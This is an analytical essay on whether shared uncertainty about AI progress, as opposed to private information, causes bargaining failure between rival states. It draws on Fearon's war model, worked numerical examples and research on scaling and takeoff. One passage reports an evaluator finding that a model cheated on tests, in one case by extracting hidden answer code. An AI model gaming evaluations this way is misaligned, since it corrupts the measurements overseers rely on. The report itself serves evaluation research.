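# Shared uncertainty about the course of AI as a cause of bargaining failure

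## Bargaining, conflict, and the difference between a secret and an unknown

A bargaining failure happens when two sides fight, or waste resources in some other way, even though some agreement would have left both better off. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to rivalries between governments and between companies over advanced AI. The rivals might all prefer a negotiated slowdown to an expensive and dangerous race, but still end up racing.

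The parties to that rivalry know little about where it leads. Nobody can say with confidence how much capability additional computing power will add (the returns to scale), how quickly AI will pass from roughly human level to something far beyond it (the takeoff), or whether the leading state could use its lead to impose its will on every rival (a decisive strategic advantage). In the standard theory of war, uncertainty is one of the main causes of conflict, but it is uncertainty that arises because one side knows something the other does not. Ignorance that both sides share works differently, and in the simplest case it does not make agreement harder to reach.

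### Fearon's puzzle

Older accounts explained war by what the winner stood to gain. Lake and Wan (2025) recount in *Paradigm Shift* that since the mid-1990s, scholars have instead asked why two governments do not avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing on the result that a war would eventually produce. They regard this as the prevailing approach today and point to its place in widely used textbooks.

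The best-known account of war as a bargaining failure is the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon observes that once a war is over, both sides can see that they would have done better to accept the same final terms at the start and avoid the losses from fighting. This holds even for a government that expects to win and to profit by winning. Saying that a state went to war because the likely gains exceeded the likely losses, or because no world government could stop it, therefore explains little. An explanation has to show why the two sides didn't reach a settlement that both preferred to war.

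In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A settlement x gives A the share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and costs B cB. Both costs are positive, and each is measured relative to how much that state values the prize, so a state that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost even if its losses in the field would be heavy.

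From a war, then, A expects p − cA. That is its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no deal, and A gains from any settlement that gives it more. B expects 1 − p − cB from a war, which means that B gains from any settlement in which A's share is below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer every settlement in the interval

(p − cA, p + cB)

to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, exactly the amount that the two states together save by staying at peace. Fearon illustrates it with two people dividing $100, each of whom has the option of a fight that costs $20 apiece and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of 100, less 20), and every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 beats it. If one party were stronger, the range would slide in that party's favour without getting any narrower. Strength decides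 who gets the better deal, and by itself has no bearing on whether a deal exists.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially demanding. First, both states recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they have trouble estimating it. Second, neither state has a taste for risk, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize is divisible, so any share between 0 and 1 is a possible settlement. Fearon compares a leader with a taste for risk to a compulsive gambler who will eventually lose the state, though he allows that Hitler may have been such a leader. He defends divisibility by pointing out that governments can offer money or link other issues in almost any dispute, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

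### Two reasons why deals fail

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, wars between rational governments need some further cause. Fearon finds two that he thinks hold up.

One cause of bargaining failure is private information, combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Governments know things about their own forces, plans and willingness to fight that their adversaries do not. Fearon argues that a lack of information does not explain the failure on its own, because the two sides could talk. But each side also wants good terms, so a government that would back down has reason to claim that it will fight. Its adversary knows this and discounts the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written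 days earlier that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain.

Concealment can be as damaging as bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to information that only the Japanese had. They had far better intelligence on Russian strength in the region, and they knew better what their own recently reformed army could do. They could not convince the Russians by saying that their troops were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and they could not explain how they meant to win without spoiling the plan.

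Fearon's other cause is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

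The same thing can happen between states when attacking first confers a large advantage. Suppose A's chance of victory is pf if A strikes first and ps if B does. A will keep to a settlement x only if x is at least pf − cA, and B will keep to it only if x is no more than ps + cB. When the advantage of surprise, pf − ps, is greater than the combined costs cA + cB, no value of x satisfies both conditions. Both states would still prefer some settlements to war, but none of those settlements would hold. Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, is a similar problem, since the rising state cannot commit in advance to being moderate once it has risen.

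Fearon grants that indivisible stakes are a third logical possibility, though he finds it less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these cases are really commitment problems too. He also thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information, which in his view often explains long wars poorly.

Supporters of the theory acknowledge its limits. It treats each state as a single rational decision-maker, and Lake and Wan name doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to it. Fearon concedes that secrets and the absence of a world government are permanent features of international politics, so neither can explain by itself why one crisis ends in war and another does not. The theory is useful because anyone who applies it to a proposed cause of conflict, including uncertainty about AI, has to explain how that cause keeps two states from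 a deal that both would prefer.

### Failures short of war

The argument applies to any dispute, military or not, in which failing to reach a deal wastes something that a settlement would save. "Bargaining failure" can therefore cover open war, sabotage of a rival's AI projects, and a treaty or slowdown that the parties never agree to or that later collapses.

If a slowdown fails, the outside option is continued racing, which wastes money, encourages haste and risks a disaster that would hurt both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence, assumes that a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe and a state that pauses completely accepts none. Fearon's range applies if p is the share of the prize that A expects from continuing to race, and cA and cB are what each side expects to lose from the race.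 As long as those losses are real and both sides count them, an agreement can leave both better off.

Both of Fearon's causes appear in competition over AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies them to rivalry over artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state builds it, mostly because of commitment problems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies how a deal can fail without war. It models AI firms that could agree to pace their development, and assumes that a rival sees a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before the other responds, and the more attractive it is to break the agreement. Secrecy therefore worsens the commitment problem in this model.

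### The exchange-of-files test

Some facts about AI are known to one rival but not the other, as the quality of the Japanese army was in 1904. Other questions are ones that nobody can yet answer. To tell the two apart, suppose that both governments handed over every file they had, including military plans, cabinet minutes, internal test results and the records of every training run, and that each believed what it read. Any question this exchange would settle concerns private information, and any question it would leave open is a matter of shared uncertainty.

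Intelligence officers have long made a similar distinction. Joseph Nye, who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, described it to a government commission as the difference between secrets and mysteries (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*, 1996). He said a secret was something a spy could steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. Stealing does not help with a mystery, because the people a spy would steal from do not know the answer either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in a year, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

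Whether uncertainty would survive an exchange of files is a slightly stricter test than whether it would survive theft. For example, neither of two governments may know which country has the more capable unreleased AI system, and a spy who read only one side's papers would not find out. But the two sets of papers together may answer the question, in which case the answer was a secret divided between the two governments. Shared uncertainty is what remains after both sides have exchanged their files.

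For many questions, exchanging information would resolve only part of the uncertainty. Fearon writes that two rational states that pooled their military information would reach a consensus estimate of how a war would go. They might agree, for instance, that state A had a 60% chance of winning, but they would still not know whether it would win.

Models of AI rivalry contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's work on signalling to a situation in which State A may acquire a decisive strategic advantage. A knows whether it would then use that advantage to violate State B's sovereignty. B does not know this, and might start a preventive conflict out of fear. If A's leaders had already decided, B could find out from a complete and honest set of A's files. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a single number, the same for both states, to represent uncertainty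 about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it would take to build. Neither state knows more about this than the other. The paper suggests that removing the uncertainty might encourage a confident front-runner to race.

No government will carry out the full exchange. Even allies hesitate over much smaller disclosures. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes could share with their counterparts in other countries, and finds reasons for caution throughout. Companies might stop confiding in the institutes if their commercial secrets were passed on. Every additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, and leaked model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) could help a competing state catch up. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous can also help someone make it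 dangerous.

Official ambitions between rivals are even more modest. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging methods and warnings in this way would leave most secrets undisclosed. The test is still useful because it shows which disagreements openness could resolve in principle.

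### One example, worked both ways

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether an uncertainty is shared. Suppose A's probability of winning a war against B is either 0.8 or 0.4, and the two are equally likely. The probability might depend on whether a new kind of weapon works, or on whether an AI system A is developing gives it the military advantage its builders hope for. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B makes A one final offer, which A accepts if it is worth at least as much to A as war. Otherwise, A fights.

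In the first case, neither side knows which probability is the true one, so both put A's chance of winning at the average, 0.6. War is worth 0.5 to A (0.6 less the cost of 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 less 0.1), so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. B offers 0.5, A accepts, and B keeps the other 0.5. They avoid war even though both are about as ignorant of the military balance as they could be.

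Now suppose only A learns the truth. A strong A, with a 0.8 chance of victory, can expect 0.7 from fighting and will refuse anything less. A weak A can expect only 0.3 from fighting and will accept an offer of 0.3. B cannot tell which it faces, and has two offers worth considering, 0.3 and 0.7.

If B offers 0.7, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.3 for certain. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, while a strong A goes to war. In that war B has a 0.2 chance of winning and loses 0.1 to the fighting, so it gets 0.1 on average. A is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the low offer is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 to B. The low offer is therefore better for B, and it leads to war half the time.

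Finally, if the two exchange their files, B also knows whether A is strong or weak. B then offers 0.7 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one. A accepts in both cases, so there is again no war.

| Who knows A's true strength | B's offer to A | Chance of war | Average result for A | Average result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A | 0.3 | one half | 0.5 | 0.4 |
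| Both | 0.7 if A is strong, 0.3 if weak | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Uncertainty about the weapon is greatest in the top row, but war can occur only in the middle row. A also gains nothing, on average, from being the only one to know. With a half chance of a war that destroys 0.2, the two sides together lose 0.1 on average, and here B bears all of that loss.

In the middle case, a strong A would like to tell B the truth and get its 0.7 without a fight, but its word is not enough. If B raised its offer on hearing that A was strong, a weak A would say the same, and B could not tell the two apart. This problem does not arise when neither side knows the answer, because a government cannot bluff about a fact it does not know.

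The example uses particular numbers, but the harmlessness of the shared unknown is general under Fearon's assumptions. Let p vary with some unknown quantity, such as the returns to scale in AI, and suppose that both sides hold the same odds on that quantity. Write E[p] for the average of p over those odds. War is then worth E[p] − cA to A and 1 − E[p] − cB to B, and the bargaining range is

(E[p] − cA, E[p] + cB).

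The bargaining range is still cA + cB wide. Possible values of p that lie close together, at 0.59 and 0.61, give the same range as values that lie far apart, at 0.2 and 1, if both pairs average 0.6. In a sense, the shared unknown was in Fearon's model from the beginning, because a war is a gamble whose outcome neither side can foresee, and p is the odds on that gamble. Not knowing p exactly adds an earlier gamble over its value, and two sides that agree about both gambles can bargain over the average.

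The harm done by the secret is less general and depends on how large the secret is compared with the cost of fighting. Compared with the safe offer of 0.7, the low offer saves B 0.4 when A is weak and loses B 0.2 when A is strong. If A's possible chances of victory had been 0.65 and 0.55, the low offer would have saved only 0.1 when A was weak and still lost 0.2 when A was strong, so B would have made the safe offer and the secret would have done no harm.

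Who makes the offer also matters. If A made the final offer instead of B, it could demand 0.7 whether it was strong or weak. B would learn nothing from the demand, would still expect 0.3 from a war, and would be just willing to accept. But Fey and Ramsay (2011) show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that no procedure can rule out war when states have private information about their strength, the costs of war are low enough, and each side remains free to reject a settlement and fight.

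The example is right at the boundary of that result. If the cost of fighting falls from 0.1 to 0.09 for each side, a strong A insists on 0.71 and an uninformed B expects 0.31 from war, which add up to 1.02 when the prize is only 1. A peaceful procedure cannot solve this by giving a weak A less, because a weak A would then pretend to be strong.

Secrets about the cost of war, or about a state's resolve, are less dangerous. Fey and Ramsay point out that if both sides know p, an arbitrator can propose a settlement equal to p, which neither side has reason to reject, whatever its private costs. So a state's secrets about its AI capabilities are potentially more dangerous than its secrets about its resolve, at least where those capabilities would decide a war. All of this, like Fey and Ramsay's model, assumes a common prior, which means that people with the same information hold the same probabilities.

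### When a shared unknown can block a deal

A shared unknown does not prevent agreement by itself, but it can when combined with another factor. The same example shows four ways this can happen.

The two sides may read the same evidence differently. Fearon left disagreements that come from the complexity of the world out of his theory because he considered them a failure of full rationality, but they can make bargaining fail even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose A is convinced that its chance of victory is 0.8, and B, looking at the same files, is convinced that A's chance is 0.4. Allowing for the costs of war, A will demand at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.5. No settlement is acceptable to both sides when the gap between their estimates is larger than their combined costs of war.

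Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect even when governments agree on the odds. A government that would rather gamble than receive the gamble's average value for certain will want more than 0.5 to give up its chance of the whole prize. If that preference is strong enough, it will want more than the 0.7 that B can offer. A government may also treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and then the simple average no longer describes what it thinks a war is worth.

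The prize may be indivisible. If a settlement has to give everything to one side, x can only be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A lead in AI that let its holder dominate every rival might be such a prize.

Finally, A and B may later learn the answer. Suppose they settle on 0.5 while neither knows whether the weapon will work, and a year later it turns out to work. War is now worth 0.7 to A, but the agreement gives it only 0.5, so A has good reason to demand new terms. B can foresee this when it signs. If B expects power to shift far enough against it, and A cannot commit to the original terms, B may prefer to fight before they find out whether the weapon works.

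## Which uncertainties about AI are secrets and which are unknown to everyone

Suppose the United States and China exchanged all their files, and every AI laboratory in both countries opened its records. Each government would learn a great deal about the other's programme, including how good its best models are and what it plans to do with them. But neither would learn how far AI will improve over the next decade, because no file in either country contains the answer.

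### What the exchange would settle

The capability of unreleased models is the clearest example of a secret. Companies can use a new system internally for months before they sell it, so a company may have test results for a model that its rivals do not know exists. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite photographs, but the photographs do not show which algorithms run inside.

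Algorithmic methods are secrets too. A better training method lets a laboratory reach the same capability with less computing power, and whoever discovers it can write it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) ranks the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest gaps in public knowledge of AI progress.

Uncertainty about the security of model weights is mostly a matter of secrets, with each side holding part of the information. The defender knows its own precautions, and the attacker knows its tools and what it has already stolen, which may include a copy of a model that the laboratory does not know was taken. Some uncertainty would remain even if the two sides shared all this information, because there may be flaws that neither has found.

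A government's present intentions are also a secret, but today's cabinet minutes could not show what a different cabinet will want in ten years. That is a mystery of the same kind as Nye's question about Yeltsin.

### How much capability more computing power will buy

Other questions, such as how much AI models will improve with scale, would stay open even if rivals shared what they knew. To predict this improvement, developers rely on scaling laws, patterns that relate a model's performance to its size and to the computing power used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that these patterns have held as model size grew by a factor of about a million, but warns that they are regularities in past data and may break down at scales nobody has tried. It estimates that the largest training runs could use 125 times more computing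 power by 2030. Two rivals that pooled their results would have more data, but none from scales beyond those already tried.

The curve also doesn't show much of what a government wants to know. Scaling laws predict technical scores, and a better score may be worth little in practice. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Particular skills can also appear suddenly while average performance rises smoothly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The *Report* notes that such sudden gains make it hard to predict when a strategically important ability will appear.

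There is a further difficulty in separating the contribution of computing power from that of better algorithms, since the two have grown together. Researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement the extra computing power does not explain. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this progress depends on scale. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, algorithms have improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest ones. The authors illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

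C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability as long as A is smaller than T. Once A exceeds T, further improvements add nothing, and capability stays at T² until more computing power arrives. The true relationship is probably less abrupt, but until somebody measures it, neither side can say how much a chip shortage would hold a country back.

### The research feedback loop

AI systems now help to develop their successors. In this research feedback loop, a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms, which then produce a more capable model. The loop's strength is unknown, including whether it could keep AI progress accelerating with no increase in human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call that a self-sustaining acceleration.

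They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

(direct effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1.

Algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate if the total is exactly 1, but growth gradually slows if it is less than 1. The direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors because ideas get harder to find, so a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to raise the total above 1.

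To attach numbers to this condition, the authors rearrange it as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If both triple every year, as assumed here, the return is 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data imply a value of about 6.5 for the last term, which means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research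 15% more productive.

The paper estimates that AI raises engineers' productivity by about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, though the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, according to the paper. On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. In the paper's view, however, the loop is getting stronger, and the paper does not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

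Small changes to the inputs can reverse that answer. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report* says that studies cannot rule out any rate between twofold and sixfold. If the rate were twofold and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 24%. If it were tenfold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. The gain is also uncertain. In another survey cited in the paper, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

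### From the loop to a takeoff

Even if researchers could measure the loop precisely today, they could not be sure how fast a takeoff would be, because the loop could weaken or strengthen later. Laboratories might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. AI might also speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before.

Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration could end early if AI can improve only some of the processes a model depends on. Suppose there are two such processes and their compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and that AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. A hundredfold improvement in A₂ raises A only to about 0.99. Researchers would see rapid progress at first, but it would stall before overall efficiency had doubled.

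Progress could also be fast but narrow. The skills that help AI improve algorithms, such as writing code and solving problems with answers that are easy to check, might advance much faster than the skills that matter to the wider economy. The paper considers this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across the board. A government that saw its rival's software research speeding up would not know whether the rival's economy was about to speed up too.

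No takeoff has ever happened, so there is none to measure, and some of these questions may have no answer until somebody builds the systems. Events outside the laboratory also matter. Nye observed that an estimate that Iran would need ten years to build a nuclear weapon alone might need drastic revision once the Soviet collapse put nuclear material and expertise on the black market. For AI, the equivalent could be a fall in investment or a change in public opinion. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

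The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four plausible scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with the OECD. If progress stalls, AI will do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support. If progress slows, AI will be a useful assistant that still cannot robustly learn new skills. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI will complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. The *Report* finds little agreement among experts about which scenario is most likely. Even if two governments shared all their files, they would still have to consider all four scenarios when they bargained.

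### From capability to military power

A government might know exactly how capable its AI is without knowing how much it would help in a war. In the bargaining model, the unknown is how much a given lead in AI changes p, the probability of victory. Test scores do not measure this effect, and there has been no war between states with very advanced AI from which to estimate it.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could not test the plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If the two states exchanged files,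 the attacker would learn about the decoys but would still be nearly as ignorant as its target about whether an enormously complex, untested attack would work. Specialists can therefore disagree about whether any lead in AI could be decisive, even if neither side is hiding anything. Burdette and Demelash leave that question open in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and ask what would follow for war if AGI did transform the balance of power.

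In another chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, since it would give states a shared understanding of the risks. Transparency would help with the uncertainties she names, because most of them are secrets, but it would do much less to show how AI capability translates into military power.

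### What a laboratory knows about its own models

Some uncertainties are partly secret and partly unknown to everyone. For example, a laboratory has measurements that outsiders lack, but these only partly show how strong the research feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that laboratories could publish to help estimate its strength. Publishing those data would reduce the uncertainty in each part of the calculation but not eliminate it.

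| Quantity | What a laboratory could disclose | What could stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Computing power used to train its models since 2024 | Whether the gains would be the same at other scales |
| Growth in research inputs | Staff numbers, and spending on experiments and on internal use of AI | How to adjust for computing prices that fall quickly while wages do not |
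| Need for computing power in experiments | Spending on experiments by field and year | What its researchers could have achieved with more or less of it |
| Effect of better AI on research | Staff surveys and records of how its researchers use AI | How much the next model will help |

Some of this evidence may not exist even inside the laboratories, since a laboratory has no result to disclose from an experiment it has never run. The paper suggests one such experiment, in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but notes that it would be expensive.

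A single finished model can be hard to measure too. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

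The result depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating. If METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. A rival that received every log from the tests would still have to choose among the same estimates.

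OpenAI did share other benchmark scores with METR. From these and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. A foreign government reading the post would see METR's judgement but not all of the evidence behind it.

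Partial private knowledge is less dangerous than full private knowledge, and it may do no harm. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning a war is either 0.8 or 0.4, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and B makes the only offer. If A has private measurements that are right 70% of the time, good results raise A's estimate of its chances to 0.68 and bad results lower it to 0.52. A will then accept 0.58 or 0.42 respectively. B would gain 0.16 by offering 0.42 instead of 0.58 if A's results were bad, but would lose 0.2 in a war if they were good. Good and bad results are equally likely, so B offers 0.58, which A accepts either way. B gains by risking the lower offer only if A's measurements are right more than 75% of the time.

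### How far disclosure answers the arguments about war

The essay that applies Fearon's two causes of war to superintelligence treats uncertainty about capabilities as an information problem. Its examples are the algorithms a data centre runs and the models a company keeps for internal use. Disclosure would remove the uncertainty about both. The essay argues that greater uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities raises the risk of war, because negotiation is harder without common knowledge of relative strength. This is reasonable for such secrets, but it does not extend to the future course of AI, since two governments that had shared everything they knew would have common knowledge of their present strength and of how little either could predict. The essay also estimates that a state that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.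 This estimate, which the essay uses in its argument about commitment problems, is a guess about something nobody knows.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers a conflict between people and AI systems rather than between states, but many of its points apply to both. Goldstein defines an information failure as a disagreement about the chance of victory, which covers more than private information. He expects such failures mostly because AI's strength is hard to estimate. For example, benchmark scores do not translate into odds of winning, AI systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and there is no record of earlier wars of this kind. Nearly all of these difficulties would remain even if both sides disclosed everything they knew, because neither side knows how strong AI is.

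Goldstein anticipates the objection that both sides may find a question equally hard and so agree about the odds. He replies that people and AI systems may analyse the same data differently and that people may be overconfident. Both problems could remain even if the two sides shared their data. He adds that each side may bluff, and that bluffing may work better when capabilities are so uncertain. Full disclosure would end the bluffing, but without it, false claims would be harder to expose because AI is difficult to measure.

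He discusses the growth of AI, including scaling laws, sudden new abilities and AI that improves itself, elsewhere in the paper under power shifts. He classes these shifts as a commitment problem that can lead to war even when both sides have perfect information.

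## How rivals with the same evidence reach different forecasts

Two governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If one accepted METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and the other accepted the lowest, they would disagree about the pace of AI even though neither was hiding anything.

Political scientists disagree about whether rational states can come into conflict because they draw different forecasts from the same evidence. They differ over what counts as rational, and over whether a state should become less confident when it sees that its rival is confident.

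### How large a disagreement has to be

Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning a war, and let b be B's estimate of A's chance. A expects a − cA from fighting and will accept no smaller share. B expects 1 − b − cB, so it will let A have at most b + cB. They can settle only if a − cA is no more than b + cB, or in other words if

a − b ≤ cA + cB.

A deal is possible only if the gap between the two sides' estimates is no larger than their combined losses from fighting. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. A wants at least 0.6 of that value and B will concede at most 0.5, so they cannot reach a deal.

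Both governments in this example know that war is wasteful, and both believe that a bargaining range exists. But A thinks it runs from 0.6 to 0.8, while B thinks it runs from 0.3 to 0.5. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, infers from Fearon's work that states can build anything they know before a war into a settlement that averts it. Open disagreement is an exception, because A and B may know each other's estimates exactly and still find no share that satisfies both.

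This can happen even when a government expects to lose. If A gives itself a 0.45 chance of winning and B gives A only 0.2, A still wants 0.35, but B will concede no more than 0.3.

The effect of a disagreement about AI also depends on who holds which view. Suppose A leads in AI. If A expects a fast takeoff that will make its lead permanent, and B expects slow progress that will let it catch up, then a is higher than b and a deal is harder to reach. If they swap opinions, so that A expects to lose its lead and B expects A to keep it, the same disagreement makes a deal easier. For example, with a at 0.4, b at 0.7 and the same costs, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.3 and 0.8 to a fight.

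### Why Fearon leaves these disagreements out

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Fearon considers three explanations for how rational governments could disagree about this. Emotion may distort their estimates, as when leaders believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. The world is complex, so analysts in different countries may reach different conclusions about what a new technology or tactic will do in battle. Or one government may have information that the other lacks.

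Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rational explanation for why rivals' forecasts differ. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. On this view, if analysts with the same information disagree about a complex question, some of them have handled the complexity less well than others. Fearon calls this "bounded rationality" and finds it entirely plausible. He leaves it out because he wants to know how fully rational states could end up at war, so the omission isn't evidence that such disagreements are rare or harmless.

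Harsanyi's principle is closely tied to the common prior assumption. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving any information. Under the assumption, everyone starts with the same prior and revises it by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for adjusting probabilities to evidence. If two people's estimates later differ, it must be because they have learned different things.

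In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that rational people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", a result Fearon also cites. If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal, even if the people have not shared the evidence behind them.

*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2005) gives an example that can be extended to show how rivals reach different forecasts. Six situations, numbered 1 to 6, are equally likely, and A would win a war only in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. A knows only that the situation is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B knows only that the situation is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts A's chance at 1/3.

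Now suppose A truthfully announces its estimate of 1/2. B doesn't know which situation A is in, but it knows which situations A can tell apart. A would have been certain of victory in situation 1 and certain of defeat in 3, 4 or 5. An estimate of 1/2 therefore means that the situation is 2 or 6, and B raises its own estimate to 1/2. A learns nothing new from B's announcement of 1/3. Neither side knows who would win, but after exchanging one number each, they agree on the odds.

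The announcements work only if the listener believes them, which a full and honest exchange of files would ensure. After such an exchange, two rational governments with the same prior would agree about AI, so any remaining disagreement would have to come from different priors or errors in reasoning.

### The case for different priors

Smith and Stam (2004, *Bargaining and the Nature of War*) drop the assumption that both sides start with the same prior. In their model, two nations bargain while fighting a war that follows a random walk, with each battle moving the war a step towards one side's victory or the other's. The nations start with different priors about who would win if the war were fought to a decisive end (Smith and Stam, 2006, *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*).

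The model predicts that a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. Any new fighting also tends to be shorter if the previous war was long and costly. One would expect this if battles give both sides the same evidence, which gradually brings their estimates together.

According to Fey and Ramsay, Smith and Stam defend their choice as realistic, because countries have different ideas of how the world works and so do not always reach the same beliefs from the same information. For instance, two governments might watch a new weapon being used in somebody else's war and disagree about what it would do in a war between them.

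Fey and Ramsay reply that a common prior can accommodate this case. They count education, advisers and life experience as information, and they designed the example with six situations to make the point. In their version, both countries know that news of the distant war rules out situations 3 and 4. A still puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and B puts A's chance at 1/3, because the rest of their information differs. News that both receive can widen the gap. If they also learn that the situation is not 6, A becomes certain that it will win, while B's estimate rises only to 1/2.

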